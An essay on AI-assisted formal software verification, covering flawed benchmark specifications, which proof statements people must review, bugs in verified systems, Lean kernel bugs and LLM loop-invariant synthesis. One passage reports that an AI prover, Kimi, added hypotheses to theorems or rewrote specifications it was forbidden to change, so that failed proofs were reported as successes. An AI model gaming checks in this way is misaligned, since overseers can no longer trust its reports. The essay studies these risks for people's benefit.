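Many of the errors are easy to overlook. In 15 problems, the specification uses "and" where it should use "if … then". For example, a specification for finding the largest element might require that the list is not empty and the result is its largest element. No result satisfies this for an empty list, so no program can be correct. It should require that if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element. In 12 other problems, missing parentheses change the meaning. The most common error, in 21 problems, is a formula that does not match the English description.

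An earlier experiment by the same group tested what happens after an agent finds such an error. Several AI provers tried to verify existing programs against existing specifications from CLEVER and a similar benchmark, VERINA. Together they found 23 faulty problems. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, sometimes suggested a correction and proved the corrected statement without being asked. The researchers then gave it the English descriptions and the earlier proof attempts, and it proposed fixes for all 23 problems. Numina-Lean-Agent, a system built on Claude Code, proved 20 of the corrected statements. Of the 23 fixes, nine corrected the logic of a specification, six corrected the program, five added a missing precondition, and three dealt with boundary errors.

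Those results show that when a proof fails, agents can often work out which part is wrong and repair it. But in the main study, proof attempts exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. Claude blamed the specification in 44 of the 81 flawed problems. In another 34, it wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification.

The missed errors often made the specification weaker. Claude produced a verified program for 13 of the 17 problems with errors of this kind, compared with 21 of the other 64. This is expected, since weak specifications, like the first contract for insert, are easy to meet. Failed proofs are therefore a more reliable way to correct specifications that are too strong than ones that are too weak.

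Comparing two specifications of the same problem worked better. When Claude tried to prove its own specification equivalent to the reference specification, the differences revealed most of the errors. In *AuXSpec*, too, review caught more errors than proof attempts did.

### Valid specifications that fail the equivalence test

Claude wrote at least one arguably valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8%). It proved its specification equivalent to the reference for 65 of the 80 problems (81.3%) where the reference and its helper definitions were sound. The second percentage covers only sound references because a correct specification should fail the equivalence test when the reference is wrong.

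On those 80 problems, 78 of Claude's specifications were arguably valid, but 13 of these did not pass. In each of the 13, the English description has more than one reasonable reading, and Claude's specification and the reference formalize different ones. Most differences between such readings, including those in other problems, concern inputs at the edge of what the description covers. For example, one CLEVER problem asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but leaves open whether a month may have a single digit.

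Sosso and colleagues tried to close the gap by asking Claude to list every reasonable reading of a description. For the 105 problems that had not passed with the previous prompt, it produced 290 specifications, of which only 15 matched a reference. This raised the number of sound problems that passed from 61 to 65. A proof cannot show which of two defensible readings was intended, so either the description has to be more precise or somebody has to choose a reading.

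Both figures should be read with some caution. The agents themselves judged whether their specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's arguments and found them sound. An invalid specification can also pass the equivalence test. In two cases, Claude proved its specification equivalent to a faulty reference because no program could satisfy either.

The study also shows how an agent can misuse the freedom to repair a statement. In early runs, Kimi often added a hypothesis to the theorem it was supposed to prove, or rewrote a specification it was not allowed to change. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then added a check that restored the original text. Legitimate repairs can take the same form, since supplying a missing precondition also adds a hypothesis to the theorem, so a checker can detect that the statement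 changed but cannot determine whether the change was justified.

### Whether a specification can be finished first

Software engineers were arguing about the order of specification and implementation long before AI could do either. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, opposed the view that a specification should be complete before implementation begins, for two reasons. The available technology can force a change to the specification, as when a programmer implements a stack as an array, which gives it a maximum depth. Implementation can also suggest new features. If the programmers of a text editor reuse a search routine that supports wildcards, they may decide to offer wildcards to users.

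The seL4 project supports both arguments. The 34 restrictions that came from the C proof are limits like a stack's maximum depth. After finishing the first refinement proof, the team added reply capabilities to make communication between programs more efficient.

But the evidence does not show that the top-level specification has to change. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem stayed the same throughout the Lean proof, because it contains no machine limits and nobody wanted extra features. For most CLEVER problems, Claude wrote a valid specification before any program existed. Each of those problems involves only a single function, though, while an operating system has far more limits and choices that its users will notice. Swartout and Balzer's argument is strongest for such systems.

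The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a similar process in mathematics, where proofs change the theorems they are meant to establish. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), a teacher and pupils discuss the conjecture that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube, for example, has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher begins the proof by imagining the surface as a thin sheet of rubber, and claims that after one face is cut out, the rest can be stretched flat without tearing.

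A picture frame is a counterexample. If its front and back each consist of four faces that meet at the corners, it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Its surface also cannot be stretched flat after one face is removed, because the frame has a hole in the middle. The counterexample reveals that the proof relied on an unstated lemma, that every polyhedron can be flattened this way. The pupils could define polyhedra so that picture frames don't count, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Or they could add the lemma as a condition, so that the theorem covers only polyhedra that satisfy it. The philosopher Gregory Currie describes this as changing "all P are Q" to "all P′ are Q", where P′ includes the conditions that the proof needs.

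Both responses have a counterpart in the averaging example. Treating the program's integers as unbounded excludes overflow by definition, as in monster-barring. Requiring that a + b fit into 32 bits makes the failed lemma a condition of the theorem. Five of the 23 fixes in the experiment on CLEVER and VERINA also added a missing precondition.

Lakatos also distinguishes counterexamples to a step of the proof from counterexamples to the theorem itself. For example, a false lemma in the Fermat project made more work for the agents but did not change the goal. The same is true of a counterexample to induction. Only a counterexample to the top-level claim requires someone to reconsider the specification or the code.

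Lakatos's account is a less reliable guide to the right repair. A mathematician who adds a condition gets a true theorem about fewer polyhedra, and the excluded ones, such as picture frames, do no harm. But inputs excluded by a software specification can still arrive, and an attacker can send them on purpose. Programmers can also change the code so that the original claim becomes true, an option Lakatos's pupils lack.

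### Presenting the specification as if it had come first

Parnas and Clements (1986) accepted in *A Rational Design Process* that no real project moves straight from requirements to code. Customers don't know exactly what they want, programmers discover important details only during implementation, and outside events change the requirements. Even the neat program developments in textbooks show what the author "wishes he had done, not what actually did happen".

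Parnas and Clements nevertheless recommend writing the documents that an orderly process would have produced. If a later discovery invalidates a document, the team should rewrite it and every document that depends on it, as if the new decision had been there from the start. They compare this to mathematics, where the published proof is usually very different from the first one found. Readers want to understand why the theorem is true, and they don't need to retrace its discovery to do so. As evidence that this approach is practical, Parnas and Clements cite the requirements document for the A-7E aircraft's software. Years after its completion, testers still used it to choose tests, and programmers used it to work out what a change could affect.

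The approach suits formal proofs particularly well because a proof checker rejects a proof that no longer matches its theorem, whereas ordinary documents can go out of date without anyone noticing. The final seL4 theorem connects the final abstract specification to the C code, and the hundreds of earlier versions don't affect its validity. A reader can start with the specification even though the team finished it late. The main drawback is having to redo the proofs after each change, as with reply capabilities.

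Berry and Wing (1984) suggest another reason why the order of work may matter less than it seems. They note that teams have produced good software both by writing a specification first and by building a prototype first. Both methods may work because the final implementation is the second time people think carefully about the problem. The seL4 project used both a specification and a prototype, so it cannot show which mattered more. But its C programmers were working through the design again, and the lack of algorithmic flaws in their code fits Berry and Wing's suggestion.

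Revising a specification to look original hides from reviewers which parts are there only because a proof failed. Parnas and Clements partly remedied this by recording every alternative they rejected, along with why they had considered it and why they rejected it. For the averaging function, such a record would show that the first proof failed for a = b = 2,000,000,000, and that someone added a precondition although 64-bit addition would have preserved the original guarantee. The finished contract contains only the precondition, which a reviewer could easily mistake for a user requirement.

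## Which intermediate statements people need to read

Reviewers have to read a program's contract, including any precondition that someone added only to finish the proof. They may not have to read the invariants and lemmas used in the proof, because these do not appear in the finished theorem.

### Why invariants can go unread

Hoare's rule for loops combines the three conditions that an invariant has to meet. Here I is the invariant, B is the loop's test, and P and Q are the precondition and postcondition:

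```
1. P implies I
2. {I and B} body {I}
3. (I and not B) implies Q
Therefore: {P} while B do body {Q}
```

The invariant appears in all three premises but not in the conclusion. If one person verified the summation program with the invariant i ≤ n and s = i(i + 1)/2, and another used the clumsier invariant from Apt and Olderog's construction, they would prove the same theorem.

Logicians would call the invariant a witness. The factors 89 and 97 are a witness that 8,633 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them to check, no matter who found them or how. Likewise, any invariant that passes the three checks establishes the conclusion, however odd it looks. For the summation program, the invariant "true" passes the first two checks but is too weak for the third, while "false" passes the last two but fails the first because no starting state satisfies it.

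The same argument applies to lemmas and refinement relations, which also don't appear in the final theorem, and to definitions that only the proof uses. If an AI prover defines "balanced tree" wrongly and uses the term only in a lemma, the lemma is about some other kind of tree, but the theorem it helps to prove is still true.

If the checker works and the proof assumes nothing unproved, reading the invariants can't show that the theorem is false, though it might show that the proof will be hard to maintain. Readers also need to know what the theorem's conclusion means. People still need to read the statements in the next part, even though these can look intermediate and an AI may have written them only to finish a proof.

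### Six exceptions

A top-level statement depends on every definition it uses, wherever that definition is stored:

```
sorted(xs) means: xs[i] ≤ xs[j] whenever i = j
sort(xs)   ensures: sorted(result)
```

If a definition of "sorted" mistakenly says i = j instead of i < j, it compares each element only with itself. Every list then counts as sorted, and a program that returns its input unchanged meets the contract. Sonny demonstrates the problem in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* with seven tiny Lean files, six of them misleading. Most of the six appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Automated checks catch the three that rely on axioms, placeholders or skipping the kernel. The other three misuse definitions or types and pass every check, including one by a second kernel, so only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the problem.

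Assumptions can also sit inside the code, where a reader of the contract won't see them:

```
assume a + b fits into 32 bits
return (a + b)/2
```

With this body, a verifier accepts the averaging function against its original contract, which specifies the right answer for all inputs. But the theorem doesn't cover sums too large to fit, because the "assume" statement lets the verifier rely on the sum fitting without anyone having to prove it. An axiom in a proof assistant has the same effect. A precondition would at least require verified callers to prove that the sum fits.

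The contract of external code is an assumption too, because the verifier never examines that code:

```
external recv(socket)
    ensures: result is one complete request
```

Lean has a similar weak point. To save time, a proof can rely on the output of compiled code, and Lean's manual warns that this can produce invalid proofs wherever the compiled code and the logical definition disagree. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, found such a disagreement in a function that cuts pieces out of strings. It occurred at an extremely large position and allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean marked with blue check marks even though the kernel was not at fault.

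A theorem can also be true because its conditions contradict each other:

```
requires: 3^x = 5, where x is a natural number
ensures:  3^(x+2) = 51
```

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 study by Cornish and colleagues. Cornish's team gave an AI system the deliberately wrong step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" to translate into Lean. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem is vacuous, meaning that it applies to no x and is trivially provable.

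A vacuous contract for a helper function is usually discovered because no caller can be shown to meet its precondition. The top-level contract may have no verified caller, so its vacuity can go unnoticed. Using a prover to find one input that meets the precondition rules out complete vacuity.

Proofs about software also need a model of the machine and its surroundings:

```
model:   after a crash, the disk holds all of the new data or none of it
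machine: a crash can leave half of the new data on the disk
```

Even a proof about compiled code depends on such a model. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover inputs under 64 MB in a modeled RISC-V and Linux environment. Anyone who runs the libraries on other hardware or uses them on larger files needs to know these limits.

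Sometimes a proof is about a model of the program rather than its code. Tolmach and Klaus recount that researchers asked Claude to describe in TLA+, a language for modeling concurrent systems, how the database Etcd implements Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification in the Raft paper's appendix, which had little to do with Etcd's code. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, an AI kept old votes in a set, while the real code overwrites them. We could have a correct proof about either model and still learn little about the real program.

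Contracts between components become top-level for whoever relies on them:

```
submit(command)
    ensures: the cluster executes command at least once
```

If one verifier checks both sides of this contract, nobody needs to read it, because the caller's proof fails if the contract is too weak. But another team may write unverified code that submits "add 1 to the counter", and the count will be wrong if the cluster executes that command twice. That team has to read the contract and notice that the words "at least" allow this.

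Finally, later work may reuse an invariant:

```
invariant: a has no duplicates
count():   return length(a)
```

The set in the refinement example did not need the invariant ruling out duplicates until somebody wrote `count`. If an AI prover later switches to the design that allows duplicates, a verified `count` will fail its proof, while an unverified one will start returning wrong numbers. This exception is milder than the others because the original theorem was always sound, and only people who reuse the invariant need to read it.

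### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence on which exceptions matter in practice predates the AI provers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, Chapar and the Verdi implementation of Raft, whose proof has 90 invariants. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read the code, tested it under network and disk failures, and found 16 bugs.

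| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk (the "shim layer") | 11 | Verdi deleted its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar client repeated the condition of the "if" around it, so it always succeeded |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the solver crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program was verified, even one that asserted "false" |
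| Implementation of the protocols | 0 | |

None of the bugs were in an invariant or a lemma, as expected from the soundness argument. Fonseca and colleagues also found no mistakes in the protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking. Users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in four mature but unverified systems within a year. The two groups of systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but protocols are hard to get right and the proofs evidently helped.

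Most of the 11 shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server relied on recv returning a complete request, as in the contract above, and crashed when only part of one arrived. Chapar used UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets, for an algorithm that requires a reliable network, so a duplicated packet could overwrite newer data with older data. One crash happened in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. When a recovering machine was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory, which the proof didn't model.

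IronFleet's specification shows how a contract at a boundary can mislead readers. The server filtered out duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. IronFleet's developers did not consider the omission a bug, because they had known about it and thought applications could do the filtering, but they added a comment to warn readers.

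The faulty specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools were typically a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines, yet experts had missed the mistakes in them. The sample was only 16 bugs in three prototypes, so the proportions may not hold for other systems, but similar bugs still occur. In a more recent experiment reported on kirancodes.me, Claude ran over 105 million automated tests on a verified file-compression library written in Lean. It found four inputs that caused crashes and a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the library's proofs did not cover.

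### Buzzard's four questions

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed a way to examine AI-written Lean proofs in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The occasion was OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard's four questions, shortened slightly, are:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
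3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The first question is the only one that needs a person who understands the subject. Buzzard's simplest example is a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still looks right and compiles, although no proof of it will compile.

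Code can also prove less than the paper claims. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper.

Understanding a statement can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most exotic definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove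 it.

That is reasonable for a classification, since a wrong definition of one group would probably make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable. It would be weak evidence for most software contracts, because a wrong definition can also make a theorem easier to prove. The faulty definition of "sorted" did this, and the flawed CLEVER specifications that Claude's proofs failed to expose were often too weak as well.

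Answering the second question, which requires compiling the code, can also take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the pages of an AI-written website. Six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, and eight theorems now relied on an axiom that, according to the pages, they avoided. The most problems came up under the question about meaning, where AI agents compared the pages with the files and the site corrected 13 sentences that claimed more than the files proved.

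### What comparator checks

For the third question, Lean's users have comparator, which compares a person's trusted "challenge" file with the prover's "solution" file. As the documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, explains, the tool builds both in a sandbox, which limits what malicious code could do to the computer. Then it makes three checks:

- The theorem, and every definition its statement uses, must be the same in both files.
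- The proof may use only axioms from an approved list.
- Lean's kernel must accept everything in the solution, and users can require a second kernel to accept it as well.

Comparator puts the soundness argument into practice by allowing any lemmas in the solution. It fixes both the text of the theorem and the definitions it uses. If a prover changed i < j to i = j in the definition of "sorted", the first check would fail.

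The tool can't check whether the challenge file expresses what its writer meant, and it offers little protection where the challenge leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. In the documentation's example, the challenge is to settle the Riemann hypothesis by replacing X in "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if X" with "true" or "false", but a prover could define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the theorem in one step. Lean's developers therefore require an additional check of every such definition, possibly by a person.

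### When the checker is wrong

The kernel bug of July 2026 challenges the whole argument because it let the kernel accept a false theorem. It became known through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar had produced with AI assistance. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel skipped a check on certain parameters of data types if the data never used them. The false proof hid an invalid expression in such a parameter. The second checker, nanoda, did check these parameters, but a week-old version still had a bug of its own.

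De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checking still works, since the attack needed two different bugs at once. Paulson, who created Isabelle, was less impressed. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura could point to several. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all the ones the AI found.

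Someone who had read only the statement of the Collatz theorem would have been fooled, because the flaw was in the proof. Reading the proof would probably not have helped much, though. The invalid expression was in an obscure position that Lean's normal input language can't produce, and a reader of 13 million lines would be unlikely to spot one like it. Better checkers are a more promising remedy than reading proofs.

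*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a single command to run them all. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Bugs in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, and a translation into Rust guards against those.

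Breitner, who supervised the work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. That is reassuring about current agents, but people who expect provers to work against them will want several up-to-date checkers.

### Are definitions easier to check than proofs?

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the programmer Alperen Keles (2026) accepts that proofs need no outside review, but argues that the definitions, models and provers behind them are all hard for people to check. A proof makes a claim about every possible input, so a mistake in any of these parts can undermine it. A bug report concerns a single failing input, which anyone can try.

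Keles also thinks that we used to trust the phrase "formally verified" for reasons that no longer apply. When specialists verified seL4 or the C compiler CompCert, their reputations depended on proving something worthwhile, and other researchers reviewed the work and built on it. AI has since multiplied the amount of verified software, perhaps a thousandfold by Keles's guess, and reviewers can't keep up. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make this complaint more broadly about AI-written mathematics. They still hold, as they did with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. They also hold that people don't have enough attention for all the new proofs.

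Defenders reply that the parts people must check are far smaller than the proofs. In the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions make up about 2% of the lines that the statement's file imports. The gap is even larger for the 123 libraries, whose proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). Engineers can also shrink the trusted parts. Leip (2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*) points out that a proof about compiled code needs no model of the programming language and no trust in the compiler. One model of the processor then works for programs in many languages.

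Keles calls this kind of proof a great example of how to reduce the problem, but thinks it solves only a small part of it, because people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

Both sides have a point, because a small amount of material can still be difficult. The faulty code and specifications in Fonseca and colleagues' study were short and written by experts. A pending Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, which is a lot for anyone to read carefully. But none of this is a reason to read the invariants too, since that would only add to the reading.

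Small size also makes it practical to test what people find hard to judge by reading. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they reported. Part of it deliberately damages the code and checks whether the proof still succeeds, which can reveal a missing requirement like IronFleet's. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running an executable model and the real program on the same random inputs and comparing the results. Such tests produce concrete cases that a person can examine, which Keles values in a bug report. Having a language model review the specification is less dependable. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written Verus specifications.

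### A rule for sorting the statements

A statement belongs to the top-level specification if somebody could change it, get the proofs accepted again, and leave users with a different guarantee. It doesn't matter which file the statement is in or who wrote it. To find these statements, start from the theorem that users rely on and collect:

1. the theorem's statement and every definition it uses, directly or through other definitions;
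2. every axiom, "assume" statement and external contract that the proof relies on;
3. the models of the program, the machine and the environment;
4. every contract or invariant that people or unverified code rely on outside the checked proof.

People don't need to read the clause i ≤ n in the summation program, since another adequate invariant would give users the same theorem. They do need to read the definition of "sorted" and the rule against two-way traffic on the narrow bridge, even though that rule first appears in a refinement layer.

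A tool can collect the definitions and axioms, as comparator does. A lock on only the text of a Dafny contract would be too narrow, because a prover could still edit the functions that the contract uses. Checking whether a model matches the real machine takes tests and experts. The fourth group is the hardest to keep complete, because it can grow without any change to the proof. For example, "a has no duplicates" joins it when somebody writes an unverified `count`.

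## How well AI systems devise invariants and lemmas

People don't have to read a clause like i ≤ n, but a person or a tool still has to find it. Houdini finds only invariants that fit its list of patterns, and an ICE learner is limited to the family of formulas its designers chose. A language model isn't restricted to a fixed set of formulas, and it can propose s = i(i + 1)/2 because its training data included similar loops and the formula for the sum. If the proposal is wrong, a solver rejects it.

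### The propose-and-check loop

Most tools that use language models this way repeat four steps:

1. The model reads the program and its postcondition and proposes clauses for the invariant.
2. A solver checks the three conditions for an adequate invariant.
3. If a check fails, the tool uses the solver's counterexample to rule out other candidates, or sends the model an error message and asks for a new proposal.
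4. The tool combines the surviving clauses with those from earlier rounds and checks the result again.

An early version by Kamath and colleagues (2023) gave the model no feedback except whether its proposal had passed. Later tools have outperformed it by making better use of the last two steps.

### Assembling an invariant from pieces

Models often find all the right pieces of an invariant but combine them wrongly. LimICE, Fan and colleagues' tool combining ideas from IC3 and ICE, therefore asks the model only for simple comparisons such as i ≤ n, without any "and" or "or". It adds the precondition, the postcondition, and the program's if-conditions and their negations. A search procedure then builds candidate clauses from single comparisons and pairs joined by "or", and tries to prove them one after another.

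The order of the clauses matters because some depend on others. LimICE's designers use Furia and colleagues' distinction between bounding clauses, which limit the range of a variable, and essential clauses, which capture what the loop computes. An essential clause may be inductive only when combined with a bounding clause. In the summation program, for example, LimICE can prove i ≥ 0 first and then use it to prove s ≥ i.

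This also changes how the tool uses counterexamples. In ordinary ICE, a proposed invariant has to exclude every bad final state found so far. For the summation program with n = 4, these might include the states (i = 7, s = 28) and (i = 4, s = 11). In LimICE, a new clause has to exclude only one of them. The clause i ≤ n excludes the first state, so LimICE drops that state from its list. The next clause, s = i(i + 1)/2, then has to exclude only the second.

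If the model stops producing new comparisons, LimICE prompts it to explain why the clauses proved so far do not yet imply the postcondition. If the search still fails, an older ICE learner that builds decision trees uses the remaining counterexamples to look for the missing clause.

With the model DeepSeek V3.2, LimICE solved 349 of 367 linear problems, in which variables are only added or multiplied by constants, and 47 of 50 nonlinear ones. The same model solved only 195 of the linear problems when asked for complete invariants without LimICE, and a decision-tree learner that uses no language model solved 263. Much of LimICE's success therefore comes from the search around the model. Even with a small model of 7 billion parameters, LimICE solved 326 linear problems, but only 32 nonlinear ones.

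Fan and colleagues isolated the benefit of proving clauses one at a time by giving the same comparisons to LimICE's search and to that of Clause2Inv, an earlier tool that looks for the whole invariant at once. After ten rounds, LimICE's search had solved an average of 46 nonlinear problems and Clause2Inv's 36. The difference was smaller for linear problems, at 309 against 298. One program that only LimICE solved illustrates the advantage. By the end, the tool had collected 91 comparisons and built from them an invariant of seven fairly simple clauses. If each clause pairs two comparisons, there are 4,095 candidates for a single clause but more than 10²¹ for all seven together.

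### Finding the error in the model's reasoning

A counterexample shows that an invariant fails, but not why the model thought it would work. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, describe a tool called LORIS that looks for the faulty step. Their example is a loop in which unknown() can return true or false:

```
a := 0; j := 1
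while j ≤ m:
    if unknown(): a := a + 1
    else:         a := a - 1
    j := j + 1
```

The precondition is m > 0 and the postcondition is −m ≤ a ≤ m. GPT-4o proposed the clauses −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1, j ≥ 1, and m > 0. All three are true and the loop body preserves them, but they allow j to be much larger than m when the loop exits. The missing clause is j ≤ m + 1, which bounds j from above as i ≤ n bounds i in the summation program.

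When the researchers told the model only that its clauses were correct but insufficient, it replaced the first one with the postcondition. The new clause was worse because the loop does not always preserve it, since a pass that starts with a = m can end with a = m + 1.

LORIS instead prompts the model to prove the failed condition step by step in ordinary language. In a separate session, the model translates each step into a logical implication, which Z3 checks. In the example, the model had inferred j = m + 1 from j > m at the exit. Z3 rejected this step, LORIS reported it to the model, and the model added j ≤ m + 1, which completed the proof.

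The translation into logic can be wrong. In a sample of 108 steps, Li and colleagues judged 90 translations correct. One kind of mistake was to turn the assignment x := x + 1 into the equation x = x + 1, which no number satisfies. The model may then be told that a correct step is wrong, which can waste a round. But a mistranslation cannot cause LORIS to accept a wrong invariant, because Frama-C checks the final result separately.

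Li and colleagues tested LORIS on 460 C programs, each with a single loop over numbers, and ran it five times on each. With GPT-4.1, it succeeded in 93.1% of runs, and 41.2% of these successes required at least one round of feedback. Like Fan and colleagues, they used Clause2Inv as a baseline:

| Tool and model | Programs | Success | Clause2Inv with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimICE, DeepSeek V3.2 | 367 linear | 95.1% of programs | 84.7% of programs |
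| LimICE, DeepSeek V3.2 | 50 nonlinear | 94.0% of programs | 76.0% of programs |
| LORIS, GPT-4.1 | 460, mostly linear | 93.1% of runs | 84.9% of runs |
| LORIS, GPT-4.1 | 50 nonlinear | 83.2% of runs | 76.0% of runs |

Both tools were tested on many of the same programs, but the figures don't show which is better, because the models and counting methods differed. LORIS used several times as many tokens as Clause2Inv, although a successful run with GPT-4.1 cost only about four cents.

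Feedback on single steps helps less when the model is wrong about how the whole loop behaves. One program that LORIS failed to verify has a branch that changes the sign of y, but the branch can never run. The model treated y as possibly negative, and after feedback it kept revising its clauses about negative values. In another program, the model proposed a true clause that was not inductive because it left out the variable flag. The model then weakened or deleted the clause, when it should have added flag.

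### Annotations about memory

Loops over a few numbers are fairly easy, but programs that build linked lists or trees also need annotations about memory. VeriFast, a verifier for C and other languages, uses separation logic, in which an assertion describes a part of memory and gives the code permission to use it.

Suppose list(p) means that p is the start of a linked list without cycles. In VeriFast, the programmer often has to write an "open" annotation to replace list(p) with its definition, so that the code may access the first node, and a "close" annotation to fold the pieces back into list(p).

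*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that adds a value to the end of a list. Its loop walks to the last node, and the invariant separately describes the memory for the nodes already visited, the current node, and the rest. Each iteration adds a node to the first part, so the proof needs a lemma that two adjoining segments of a list form a single segment. The function has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of annotations besides its contract.

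The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to annotate 303 C functions. They gave each model three versions of every function, with the requirements in English or in formal contracts of varying completeness. VeriFast verified 31.4% of the results. The rate was 51.2% for functions that needed only basic reasoning about memory and 11.4% for functions with loops. Each model had only one attempt per version and got no error messages, so these rates are not comparable with those of LimICE or LORIS.

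To find out what went wrong, the researchers repaired 354 failed outputs by hand and counted 1,652 errors:

| Kind of error | Share |
|---|---|
| The annotations were logically sound but left out something VeriFast needed | 71% |
| VeriFast could not parse or type-check the file | 23% |
| The annotations were logically wrong or too weak | 6% |

Almost half of all errors involved simple annotations such as "open" and "close", and VeriFast's automation could have fixed about 39% of the "open" and "close" errors. A typical error occurred in a function that merges two heaps, which are tree-like structures. The smallest value of an empty heap is defined as the largest possible integer. The model's proof relied on this fact, but VeriFast could not use it until the researchers added "open" annotations to unfold the definition. Another fifth of the errors involved lemmas, usually because the model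 had not applied one where the proof needed it.

Only 61 errors were in loop invariants, partly because few of the functions have loops. But 25 of these (41%) were logical errors, compared with 6% of errors overall. Most errors outside the invariants came from mistakes about what VeriFast requires.

### Definitions, lemmas and axioms

Models can also invent their own vocabulary for a proof. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Basic Specifications?*, use the example of a program that adds up the decimal digits of a number. It is hard to specify with ordinary arithmetic alone, but easy with a new function:

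```
digit_sum(0) = 0
digit_sum(n) = (n mod 10) + digit_sum(n / 10)   for n > 0
```

Here n / 10 drops the remainder, so digit_sum(472) is 2 + digit_sum(47), which comes to 13. The loop invariant can then be that the sum so far plus digit_sum of the remaining number equals digit_sum of the original number.

In Frama-C, a model can define the function and state useful facts about it as lemmas, which the tool must prove. It can instead state the two equations as axioms, but this is riskier because the tool accepts them without proof. If the model wrote digit_sum(n) instead of digit_sum(n / 10) on the right, then digit_sum(1) would equal 1 + digit_sum(1). This implies 0 = 1, from which Frama-C could prove anything. If the same mistake were in a lemma, the proof would fail.

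Chen and colleagues tested six models on 49 C programs under four rules. The models could use only contracts, invariants and similar basic annotations; had to add definitions or lemmas; had to add axioms; or could use anything. A program counted as verified if at least one of five runs succeeded. The researchers also compared two ways of handling errors: deleting faulty clauses, as Houdini does, or asking the model to repair them. The averages below leave out GPT-3.5-Turbo, which often ignored the rules:

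| Allowed annotations | Programs verified with deletion | Programs verified with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Basic annotations only | 31.8 | 37.4 |
| Basic, plus definitions or lemmas | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| Basic, plus axioms | 33.4 | 38.8 |
| All of these | 37.0 | 39.4 |

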